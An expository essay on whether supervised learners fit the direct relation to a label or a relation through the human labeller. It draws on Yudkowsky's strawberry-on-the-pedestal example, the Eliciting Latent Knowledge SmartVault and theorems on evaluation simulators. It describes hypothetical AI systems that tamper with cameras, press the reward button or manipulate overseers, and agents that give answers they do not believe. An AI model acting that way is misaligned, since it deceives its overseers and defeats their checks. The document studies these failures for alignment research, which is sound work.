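# Getting a supervised learner to fit the direct relation between a thing and its label, not the relation that runs through the labeller

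## What a label points to, and what a learner may fit instead

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns from examples that include the answer. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "strawberry" or "not a strawberry". The program adjusts itself until its outputs are close to the labels, then produces outputs for inputs that nobody has labelled. Very often the labels come from people who look at the inputs and record what they think they see. The *labeller* is the person or process whose judgement produces the training labels.

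Such a label carries information about both the thing in the photograph and the person who looked at it, so a learner can fit it in two ways. It can fit the *direct relation*, a rule that predicts the label from a property of the thing itself (the thing is a strawberry, so the label is positive). Or it can fit a *relation through the labeller*, a rule that predicts the label by modelling what makes the labeller give it. The two rules agree wherever the labeller is right, so a set of correct labels is consistent with both. They differ where the labeller is wrong, and most users of the program would want the direct relation in those cases.

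### How a learner fits labels

*The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard formulation. The training data are pairs $(x^i, y^i)$ of inputs and labels. The learner is a function $f_\theta(x)$ whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far an output lies from its label; for numerical labels the usual choice is the squared distance. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

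$$E(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y^i, f_\theta(x^i)\big)$$

The usual method is gradient descent, which repeats one small step many times:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tau \nabla E(\theta_t)$$

Here $\nabla E$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\tau$ sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. For large data sets, each step uses a random subset of the examples.

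These formulas don't refer to where $y^i$ came from. *The New Associationism* (2026) observes that gradient descent works the same way on labels that people assigned as on any others. A plastic strawberry labelled "strawberry" changes the parameters just as a real one does.

$f_\theta$ is now usually a deep neural network, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes as a combination of many simple functions called neurons. An *activation* is a number computed inside the network while it processes an input. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, so whatever the network represents about a particular scene must be in its activations, which change with the input.

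A model that does well in development may still do poorly in use. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that the data a model is applied to after deployment often differ from the development data, on which it was trained and tested. Two rules that give the same outputs on the development data have the same loss there, even if they behave quite differently later. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to one of these rules rather than the other.

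### Where the label sits among causes and effects

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Castro and colleagues define $A$ as a direct cause of $B$ if forcing $A$ to different values changes the likelihood of $B$ while all else stays constant. Their example of an indirect cause is sunlight, which damages skin cells and so can lead to skin cancer. Sunlight causes the cancer only through this damage, which is called a *mediator*. Once someone knows the state of the cells, also knowing the exposure doesn't help them predict the cancer. Below, *upstream* means nearer to the causes in such a graph, and *downstream* means nearer to the recorded label.

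Labels can occupy different places in the causal graph, even for the same kind of image. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. When a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and records "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", editing the photograph could change the label, so the image causes the label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the disease causes both the lesion's appearance and the laboratory finding, and the finding doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. They write that a model trained on labels that people read off images will attempt to replicate the annotation process, not predict the state of the body before the scan.

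Whether a learner is wrong to fit the relation through the labeller depends on what the label was for. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper on learning rules that hold across different data sources, closes with a dialogue between two fictional students. One recalls a lecture that described recognizing handwritten digits as inferring a cause from its effect, since the pixels result from the digit the writer had in mind. The other replies that most supervised learning predicts human annotations from pixels, in the hope that the machine will imitate the annotator's thinking. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents these as opposite viewpoints, but they seem to describe two parts of one chain, from the world to the pixels to the annotation. Fitting the relation through the labeller is right for someone who wants to copy the labeller, but a problem for someone who used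 the labeller only to find out what is in the world.

Some cases are unclear. Castro and colleagues ask whether an expert's labels might stand in for the disease itself if her visual diagnoses almost always match the biopsy, and they leave the question open.

### The strawberry on the pedestal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about aligning advanced AI with human intentions, gave the problem its best-known form. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), he imagines people who want an AI to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam. The AI needs the concept "strawberry" to do this, and they try to convey it with labelled examples.

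Two people share the work, so that their causal roles stay distinct. User1 picks objects and places them before the webcam. User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. The resulting chain is long:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

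The people mean to point at the strawberry, and they use User2's judgement and her hand to do it. Together, these are the "finger" of the title.

Several concepts sort the training cases about equally well. Besides "a strawberry on the pedestal", Yudkowsky names objects that come from strawberry farms, objects that cause User2 to think that something is a strawberry, and any chain of events that ends with the button going down. A companion page, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016), adds a concept about pixels. The AI never has access to the physical strawberry, only to a pattern of pixels, so it might learn a concept about the pixels instead of the intended one, which is about a cause of the pixels. An AI with the pixel concept could meet its goal by putting a picture in front of its own webcam.

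All of these give the same result when ordinary strawberries are on the pedestal and User2 is attentive. The table shows the results for four of them in some less ordinary cases.

| What happens | A strawberry is on the pedestal | The object comes from a strawberry farm | User2 takes the object for a strawberry | The button goes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User1 places a supermarket strawberry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
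| A realistic plastic strawberry stands there | no | no | yes | yes |
| A strawberry stands there that someone built from raw matter | arguable | no | yes | yes |
| User2 slips and hits the button while a scarf lies there | no | no | no | yes |
| A small robot runs to the button and presses it | no | no | no | yes |

The last column is "yes" in every row, and it is the only column the learner receives as a label. If an AI made a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic counts, it would get a button press. Adding a User3 who oversees User2 and can override her only lengthens the chain, since the AI may learn to model User3 too, and then manipulate or bypass that person.

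A learner may not be able to represent all the rival concepts at the start. If it can represent fruit but has no usable model of User2's psychology, it cannot fit a rule about her psychology. It may acquire such a model later, perhaps after the tests are over, and the rule it fits may then shift, because concepts further downstream account for the labels at least as accurately.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

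Yudkowsky lists two general approaches to this problem before turning to a specialised one. Neither general approach changes the kind of relation the learner fits. Under "conservatism", the AI keeps its plans as close as possible to the examples that people approved. If every training strawberry came from one supermarket, it buys the same brand there. Under "ambiguity identification", the AI recognises that "strawberry" and "thing that makes humans think it is a strawberry" are both plausible meanings, and asks its users which one they meant.

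For the specialised approach, Yudkowsky suggests defining a supervised learning algorithm that tends to internally distil, "in a predictable way", some model of causal events. Someone could then instruct the algorithm to try to learn "a simple or direct relation" between the positive instances (a strawberry on the pedestal) and the observed values of the button. The relation must not pass through the model of User2 or the model of mechanical force on the button. The designers can enforce this because they have a way to tell the algorithm that those things are "too complicated" or "too far causally downstream", relative to its own internal model.

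The word "direct" needs care. In the true causal graph no arrow runs straight from the strawberry to the button, because User2 is a mediator and everything the strawberry does to the button it does through her. Write $S$ for "there is a strawberry on the pedestal", $J$ for User2's judgement and $B$ for the button. The true structure is

$$S \rightarrow J \rightarrow B$$

and the proposal asks for a rule $B \approx g(S)$ in which $J$ does not appear. Such a rule is a deliberate simplification. It treats User2 as a transparent window, and where she errs it makes a wrong prediction about the button. That wrong prediction is what its designers are after.

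"Simple" and "direct" are also separate requirements. Simplicity depends on how much it takes to state the rule, and directness depends on which variables the rule uses and where they lie in the graph. A relation could be short and still run through User2 ("positive when she is fooled"), or it could involve only the object on the pedestal and be very intricate. Both requirements depend on the algorithm first distilling its causal model in a predictable form. Otherwise, its designers cannot know which part of the model stands for User2, so they cannot specify what the algorithm should avoid.

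In 2016 Yudkowsky was guardedly hopeful that the approach was feasible, writing that it "seems potentially susceptible to initial approach within modern machine learning algorithms". No experiment supported this judgement. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, whose own version of the problem comes next, read him as tentatively optimistic about contemporary systems and worried about sufficiently powerful ones. That is a fair reading, since he also warns that the forbidden relation may return in another form once the learner is capable enough.

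### The diamond in the SmartVault

Five years later the Alignment Research Center, a research group working on AI alignment theory, restated the problem in terms closer to neural networks. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to keep a diamond safe. The system is built around a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would earn approval.

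Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The video looks fine in both cases, but the predictor had to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that video correctly.

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a second output branch of the network that shares the part of the computation that infers what is happening. The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on situations they can judge with confidence, and hope it will also answer correctly in situations they cannot judge.

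To show how the hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it. Inference means fixing the observed variables and computing the probabilities of the rest. They assume that the human labeller reasons with a different Bayes net, which has variables such as "where the diamond is". Two reporters then fit the training answers.

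The *direct translator* maps the predictor's variables onto the human's. Suppose the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match its location.

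The *human simulator* takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor. It then runs the human's inference on them and outputs the conclusion the human would reach.

In symbols, let $z$ be the predictor's internal state, $b$ the video so far, $a$ the actions and $v(z)$ the predicted video. Let $q$ read the answer to a question off the human's variables. Then

$$\text{direct translator: } q\big(T(z)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } q\big(H(b, a, v(z))\big)$$

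where $T$ is the translation and $H$ is human inference. The first fills in the human's variables with what the person should believe, the second with what the person would believe after watching. As long as the labeller makes no mistakes in training, both have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues say that it is not obvious which of them gradient descent would find. A single mistake tips the balance towards the simulator, which copies it.

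An appendix gives an example in which every part has an exact definition. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor's state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they infer objects from the changing counts, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. To judge whether such an object is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up the probability of all histories in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. The human simulator converts each history into counts, runs the people's inference on the counts, and averages the confidence they would have. If a different arrangement of cells produced the same counts, the simulator would report the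 familiar object and the direct translator would not.

Christiano and colleagues grant that no real network is a tidy Bayes net. They want a training method that works in the worst case, so one coherent situation in which a method could produce the wrong reporter is enough to count against it. The SmartVault is therefore an argument about what training could produce, not evidence of what it usually produces.

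### How far the two scenes match

Christiano and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's page as a discussion of "essentially the same counterexample". The fake diamond corresponds closely to the plastic strawberry, and the human simulator is a relation that runs through the labeller.

Christiano and colleagues say Yudkowsky is mostly concerned with errors in the labels, and with the fact that a capable learner's model of the world will already contain the labeller. They set label errors aside for most of their own analysis because they see several promising ways to remove or tolerate them. They worry more that a model of human reasoning may be easier to learn than the correct translation, in which case inductive bias would favour the human simulator even when every label is right.

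Yudkowsky's learner has to build its causal model and fit the labels to it in one algorithm, whereas the SmartVault's predictor builds its model from unlabelled video alone, and the reporter can then read the predictor's activations. This does part of what Yudkowsky wanted internal distillation to do, but not the "predictable" part, because nobody knows in advance which activations represent the diamond.

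Access to activations does not settle which relation the reporter fits, because the human simulator also reads activations, namely those that encode the predicted video. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay on giving AI systems goals about their environment, describes the same difficulty. In its example, an AI learns a model of the world without reference to any goal, and a classifier for "building a bridge" is trained separately, with the state of the model as its input. This is progress, since one might reasonably expect the classifier to reject a film of a bridge playing on a television in front of the camera, because the modelled situation contains no bridge. But recording and labelling the examples are also physical events, so the model can represent them. The classifier could therefore still learn "situations that people labelled as building a bridge", which fits the labels at least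 as well as the intended meaning.

If an AI assembled a strawberry from scratch, Christiano and colleagues would not require a reporter to answer correctly whether it really is a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count. They would ask how it came to be there. People can follow the history of a strawberry picked from a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and an answer that claimed this history for the assembled object would be plainly false. The plastic strawberry is a better test case because it is clearly not a strawberry.

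### Ten thousand scenes

In an invented data set of 10,000 scenes of a pedestal, one labeller gives each scene one label. In 200 scenes, a plastic strawberry stands on the pedestal, and the labeller marks every one as real. The other 9,800 show real strawberries, other objects or an empty pedestal, and the labeller marks them all correctly. The direct relation ("positive if there is a strawberry") and the relation through the labeller ("positive if the labeller will take it for a strawberry") therefore agree on 9,800 scenes and disagree on 200.

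The 200 mistakes are *learnable errors*, meaning that they follow a pattern the learner could predict. A single slip of the finger when labelling a scarf would be much harder to predict from the scene. When Yudkowsky sketched a toy model of the problem, he wanted the stand-ins for User2 to sometimes err in a regular way, and the learner to have actions that could press the button directly. The learner in this example only assigns labels, so it can confuse strawberries with things that fool the labeller, but it cannot send a robot to press the button.

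The example assumes that the learner's input contains some trace of the plastic, such as a moulding seam that the labeller overlooks. Without such a trace, a plastic strawberry and a real one would look identical to the learner too, so no rule it could fit would treat them differently.

Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training can clearly tolerate any error rate significantly below one in 10,000. The 2 per cent error rate here is 200 times that threshold, so it is a severe test by their standard.

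## Working out which relation the labels favour

The error rate alone does not show which relation a set of labels favours. If the labeller had made her 200 mistakes at random, and not by taking plastic strawberries for real ones, the rate would still be 2 per cent, but a model of her would not help the learner predict any of them. So the first check on any set of labels is whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

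### Three kinds of labelling error

Labelling errors may be absent, random or learnable. They are random when nothing in the learner's input helps to predict where they fall. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate "noisy" from "systematic" mistakes in the same way, and they define a learnable mistake exactly. Let $x$ be everything the learner observes about a case, $Y$ the truth, and $E$ the verdict of the evaluator, which is their word for whoever or whatever judges the answers. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, somewhere in training,

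$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid x)$$

This means the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The probabilities come from the true causal model of the situation, so the definition is about what a learner could infer from the observations, whether or not any particular learner has done so.

Labelling a plastic strawberry with a visible moulding seam "strawberry" is a learnable mistake, because the object is most likely not a strawberry but the labeller will most likely call it one. Without the seam, the same mistake would not be learnable as long as most objects that look like this are real, because the object would then most likely be a strawberry.

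The kind of error therefore depends on what the learner can observe. In Yudkowsky's story, User2 mislabels the scarf because she slips on a banana peel. This error is random for a learner that sees only the pedestal, but a learner that also sees the control room floor can discover that positive labels are more likely when a banana peel is there.

One way to classify the errors is to relabel a random sample of scenes by a more reliable method, such as picking up the object, and look for anything in the inputs that predicts the disagreements. In the running example, a sample of 500 scenes would contain about ten plastic strawberries, and the pattern would be hard to miss. If only one scene in 10,000 contained a plastic strawberry, a sample of that size would contain none about 95 per cent of the time, so a clean sample is weak evidence that errors are absent. Relabelling also can't reveal mistakes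 that both methods make.

Some disagreements are not clearly errors. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trains reward models, which are programs that score behaviour, on people's ratings. It warns that systematic biases often shape human feedback and that simulated feedback misses this. In its eight-person study, participants often gave different ratings to runs that the environment's own reward function scored similarly. The paper interprets these differences as preferences that the reward function leaves out. Someone who wanted only the environment's score would have to count them as mistakes, which a model might learn. They did little practical damage here, since the method performed almost as well with human ratings as with simulated ones.

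The labeller may also be a program. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that labels from an AI model can reflect that model's shortcuts. It also notes that when a rule assigns progress labels by elapsed time, a high correlation between a robot's estimated progress and time may only reflect that rule. A fixed program makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, so its errors tend to be easier to learn than a person's.

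### Why a later link predicts the labels better

Yudkowsky argues that learnable errors matter because a concept about a later link in the chain can predict them, while a concept about an earlier link cannot. The later concept also covers the earlier links. If being strawberry-shaped causes User2 to press the button, then strawberry-shaped things belong to "events that end with the button going down". A concept about strawberries does not cover what happens afterwards in User2's head or at her desk, so it gets some labels wrong, such as those for the plastic strawberry and the scarf, which the later concept explains. He concludes that, for pure predictive accuracy and given enough understanding of the world, the best model of the labels will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

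Information theory gives the first step a precise form. Write $H(B \mid J)$ for the average uncertainty that remains about the button $B$ once someone knows User2's judgement $J$. In the chain $S \rightarrow J \rightarrow B$, where $S$ is the presence of a strawberry, a standard result states that

$$H(B \mid J) \leq H(B \mid S)$$

Someone who could observe the judgement would predict the button at least as well as someone who could observe only the strawberry. But the learner observes neither her judgement nor her hand. It has the scene $X$, and it must infer everything else from that. Suppose the scene is enough to tell whether there is a strawberry. Then the most that the learner can gain per scene, by going beyond the direct relation, is

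$$H(B \mid S) - H(B \mid X)$$

This is zero when errors are absent or random, because the rest of the scene then carries no further information about the label. It is positive when errors are learnable. The downstream concept always predicts the labels at least as accurately as the direct one, but it is more accurate only if the scene contains some clue to the labeller's mistakes.

Random errors also leave the learner's best guess where it was. Suppose the labeller flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the scene shows, and let $p$ be the probability that there is a strawberry. The probability of a positive label is then

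$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + p(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this exceeds one half exactly when $p$ does. The most probable label and the most probable truth are then the same, so a learner can't match the labels better by predicting something other than the most probable truth.

A later essay by Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin*, puts the accuracy argument more strongly. Its twentieth point is that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that the explanation that best predicts their answers also predicts those errors. The essay calls this a fact about the environment, not about the optimizer. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a reader quotes the point and asks for help understanding it. If the errors are learnable, the claim about the *best* explanation is correct for any learner. But a particular learner may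 not arrive at that explanation, because it may be unable to model the labeller or may need too many resources to do so.

There is some evidence that programs can model a person's judgements well enough. *TellOnce* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents that learn from corrections, tested a simulated user against records from five AI researchers, covering 357 moments when a researcher corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments when they did not. The simulator reached an F1 score of 0.906 on deciding when to correct (F1 combines the share of its corrections that were right with the share of real corrections it found, and 1 is perfect). It also stayed silent in 94 per cent of the cases where the researcher had. It was worse at identifying the preference behind a correction, which it did in about 67 per cent of cases. A learner that fits button presses needs only to predict when User2 presses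 the button, since the label does not record why. However, many corrections are presumably justified, so these figures do not show how well the simulator would predict a person's mistakes.

### Counting the cost in bits

The comparison must account for each rule's length as well as its accuracy, because a rule that includes the labeller is usually longer. One way to measure both in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, is to imagine sending all 10,000 labels to someone who already has the scenes. The sender transmits a rule and then a list of the scenes it labels wrongly. Choosing the rule that needs the fewest bits in total is called the minimum description length principle.

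The direct relation gets 200 scenes wrong. The cost of picking them out is the logarithm of the number of ways to choose 200 scenes from 10,000:

$$\log_2 \binom{10{,}000}{200} \approx 1{,}410 \text{ bits}$$

Stating that there are 200 exceptions adds about 13 bits, which makes little difference. The relation through the labeller needs no list, but its rule has to contain a model of her, which adds $M$ bits. The direct relation has the shorter total only if $M$ is greater than about 1,410.

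More data of the same kind makes this worse. With 100,000 scenes and 2,000 plastic strawberries, the list takes about 14,140 bits, while $M$ stays the same because one model of the labeller covers all the scenes. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the list grows by about 0.14 bits per scene, so even a labeller model of a million bits would be shorter than the list after roughly seven million scenes. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* remarks that scale does not remove the assumptions built into labels, and by this count scale also increases the advantage of learning them.

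| Data | List for the direct relation | List for the relation through the labeller | Direct relation is shorter if $M$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scenes, no mistakes | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10,000 scenes, 200 random mistakes | 1,410 bits | 1,410 bits | 0 bits |
| 10,000 scenes, 500 plastic strawberries that fool her 200 times | 1,410 bits | 480 bits | 930 bits |
| 10,000 scenes, 200 plastic strawberries that always fool her | 1,410 bits | 0 bits | 1,410 bits |
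| 100,000 scenes, 2,000 plastic strawberries that always fool her | 14,140 bits | 0 bits | 14,140 bits |

With random mistakes, both rules need the same list, so a model of the labeller only adds bits. In the third row, nothing shows which 200 of the 500 plastic strawberries will fool her, but modelling her narrows the search for her mistakes from 10,000 scenes to 500 and saves about 930 bits. These mistakes do not meet the definition Friedl and colleagues give, because the most probable label for any one plastic strawberry is still the correct one. Modelling the labeller therefore helps a learner scored on its probabilities, but not one that gives only its best guess. Whether errors count as random or learnable thus also depends on how training scores the learner.

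$M$ may be much smaller than you would expect of "a model of the labeller". The rule "a strawberry or a plastic copy of one" predicts all 200 mistakes, and a learner that already represents plastic might need only 30 bits or so for the extra clause. The clause would then save more bits than it adds once there are three mistakes in 10,000 scenes. Although the rule mentions no person, it is a very compact relation through the labeller, because the only reason to group plastic copies with real strawberries is that the labeller does. I think this is the more realistic threat in the running example, since the learner can find the rule without modelling anyone's psychology.

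A learner that already models people for other purposes also has less to add to fit the relation that runs through the labeller, since it needs only a pointer to that model. Christiano and colleagues similarly would not want their reporter to learn quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor, because sharing might bias it towards imitating the human.

The table also assumes that modelling the labeller adds complexity to the direct rule. This is plausible for strawberries, but Christiano and colleagues worry that for the SmartVault, a model of the human may be simpler than the correct translation. If so, $M$ is negative and the assumption fails.

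The count in bits also helps to estimate how many mistakes a training method can tolerate. Although any systematic error favours the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues argue that a method which favours the honest reporter on perfect data would tolerate a small amount of imperfection. They leave the size of this "margin of error" open. Accounting for one mistake among 10,000 scenes adds about 13 bits to the direct relation, and one among a billion adds about 30. On this measure, the margin is the largest number of mistakes whose list adds less than $M$.

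The labeller's harmless habits can use up this margin too. If the learner has to predict exactly what a person answers, then any arbitrary but regular feature of the answers, such as whether the labeller accepts half-eaten strawberries, counts against the direct relation. Christiano and colleagues suggest instead that the training procedure generate an alternative to the learner's answer and assign a loss of 1 if the alternative is unambiguously better, and 0 otherwise. This would remove the penalty for departing from the labeller's habits, but not the penalty for contradicting her confident mistakes.

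The count shows what a learner that prefers short rules would gain or lose. Neural networks do not literally minimise description length, and how they treat wrong labels has to be tested by experiment. Designers can strengthen the preference for short rules by adding a complexity penalty.

### What Friedl and colleagues prove

Friedl and colleagues reach similar conclusions without counting bits. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs whose nodes are decisions, utilities that score the result, and chance variables for facts about the world. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes when it decides. In their setting, the agent receives a question and gives an answer $D$, and the evaluator reaches a verdict $E$. The utility is 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise.

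A change in circumstances is a change in the probability distribution of some variables, as when an AI that answers questions about weather reports starts to receive reports from hotter countries. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected utility on each of them. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, he is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information, so one might hope that rewarding true answers will produce honesty.

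Training rewards agreement with the evaluator. An *evaluation simulator* answers with the evaluator's best guess. It extends the idea of the human simulator to evaluators that need not be people. According to Theorem 5.1, the first of two about the evaluation simulator, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is the evaluation simulator.

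The proof uses a question $x$ for which the most probable verdict $y_E$ differs from the most probable truth $y^*$. Such a question exists by definition. Since only agreement with the verdict earns utility, the expected utility of an answer $y$ is $\Pr(E = y \mid x)$, which is highest at $y_E$. A robustly capable agent must give the best-scoring answer, so it answers $y_E$. If its model of the world is accurate, it considers $y^*$ more likely to be true, so it gives an answer it does not believe.

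The claim about behaviour needs only the scoring rule and optimality. The claim about belief needs much more, and rests on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. They showed that an agent which performs almost optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Their result applies to almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, under two conditions:

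- **Domain dependence.** There are at least two distributions of the chance variables that call for different optimal policies, so the agent cannot do well everywhere with one fixed policy.
- **An unmediated task.** The agent's decision affects the utility directly and not by changing anything else in the world.

The second condition excludes an AI that makes plastic strawberries or sends a robot to the button. The learner in the running example meets the condition because it only assigns labels. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same set of variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions leave out the problem of translating between different concepts, which makes the SmartVault case hard.

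The last step of the proof has a small gap. It cites the result that a capable agent's best guesses are always correct, but that result holds only where the observations determine the truth, and the theorem does not list this condition. The step looks repairable, since an agent with an accurate model will still make the best guess the evidence allows. But capability on the training distributions alone does not guarantee an accurate model. An agent trained on a narrow range of cases might share the evaluator's mistaken belief and be honestly wrong, which is as bad as dishonesty for someone who wants to know what is on the pedestal.

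The second theorem (5.2) covers perfect feedback in training. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training distributions, and the training strategy is "indifferent" between the agents that are robustly capable in training, then the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every training label is right, but the AI later encounters code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

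Friedl and colleagues prove this by comparing two utility functions, one that rewards the most probable truth and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, the same policies are optimal under both. They then construct an agent that is optimal under the second function on every distribution, so it repeats the evaluator's errors. In training, this agent is also optimal under the first function, so an indifferent strategy may select it.

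### What "indifferent" leaves open

Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either of them. Under this definition, the second theorem's conclusion follows once the simulator is shown to belong to the set of capable agents, which is what the proof mainly has to establish. The theorem doesn't give a probability that training will produce the simulator. The definition also depends on what the developers know, so the result could stop applying to a training method once they understand that method better.

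They describe a strategy that is *not* indifferent, which finishes only when the agent passes a capability threshold. This separates capable agents from incapable ones, but an honest agent and a simulator would both pass. To separate those two, a strategy has to use something other than their training scores.

A strategy might use inductive bias to favour the direct relation. If gradient descent reliably found that relation whenever the two tied, and the developers had good evidence of this, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. The paper's abstract describes the result as ruling out certainty for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. That is broader than what the theorem establishes, because a strategy can score only behaviour and still have an inductive bias that the developers understand.

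A strategy might also use access to the agent's internals. Two agents that give identical answers can compute them differently, and a developer who could read the computation could reject the one that models the evaluator. One direction Friedl and colleagues would like others to pursue is feedback from interpretability methods, which examine what a network computes. Yudkowsky's proposal is also of this kind, since the learner would prefer one relation because of the variables that relation passes through.

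A preference of this kind only has to break a tie when the labels are correct, but it has to do more when they contain learnable errors, because the first theorem has no indifference condition. By the theorem's standard, a learner that fits the direct relation in the running example is not robustly capable. To recover the direct relation from these labels, a method must either keep the learner from representing what fools the labeller or make it favour the direct relation strongly enough to outweigh 200 wrong predictions.

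## Finding out what ordinary training learns

Much of the experimental work on what neural networks learn from ordinary training is about *simplicity bias*, their tendency to fit simple functions before complex ones, and sometimes instead of them.

### Simple functions come first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) tested this by following a deep image classifier through training and comparing it with smaller networks that matched its first two, four or six layers. At first, almost all the information about the labels in the deep network's outputs was also in a small network's outputs. The deep network later added to this shared information and kept it even after beginning to overfit, which means fitting peculiarities of the training examples that do not recur elsewhere.

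*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that Rahaman and colleagues (2019) found a similar order for another kind of simplicity, with their networks learning slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) offered a reason why networks favour simple functions that does not depend on the training method. Many parameter settings produce the same function, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) summarises their finding that this mapping favours functions of low complexity, so a random setting is more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that Mingard and colleagues (2025) went further and claimed that networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor.

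Language models show a similar progression. Very early in training, their predictions reflect how common each word is, and they soon develop a small subnetwork that predicts a word from the one before it. *Position* (2026), which reviews these findings, cautions that the real bias may be towards frequent patterns, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent. A simple but rare pattern of labelling errors, such as plastic strawberries in 2 per cent of scenes, should be learned early if simplicity determines the order of learning and late if frequency does.

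"Simple" also has several definitions. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use sensitivity, which for a rule $f$ on strings of $n$ bits is

$$I[f] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big(f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big)$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The output of a rule with low sensitivity rarely changes when one bit does. Peters and colleagues computed labels from clean strings, then randomly flipped some of the bits that the network would see. The labels were therefore all correct, but the inputs were partly wrong. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, still recovered the true rule when it was the parity of a few bits or a majority vote among an odd number of them. When the rule was a random function of a few bits, they typically settled on a different one. Their accuracy on corrupted strings was close to the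 best possible, but they made mistakes on clean ones.

Peters and colleagues blame the data as well as the network, because the best rule for corrupted strings is rarely more sensitive than the true rule and is often less sensitive. Similarly, if the labeller inspects the pedestal up close while the learner gets a blurred webcam picture, training could produce a cruder rule than hers even if all her labels are right.

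### When the simplest feature is a shortcut

A *shortcut* is an easily learned feature that predicts the label in training and fails elsewhere. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a data set with 50,000 training images, in which every image had two halves. One class showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other showed a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits were much easier to learn.

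To find out which half of an image a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. In four standard image networks, replacing the photographs had no effect on the predictions, while replacing the digits made them no better than guessing. The photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

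In this data set, a network loses no accuracy by ignoring the photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore made another data set from plain numbers, in which a network could reach at most 95 per cent accuracy using the simple feature, but 100 per cent using any one of the complex features. Small networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100 per cent. When the simple feature was added, they ignored the complex features completely, and their test accuracy fell to about 95 per cent. A search over training settings did not help, though Shah and colleagues note that this does not rule out a remedy within ordinary training.

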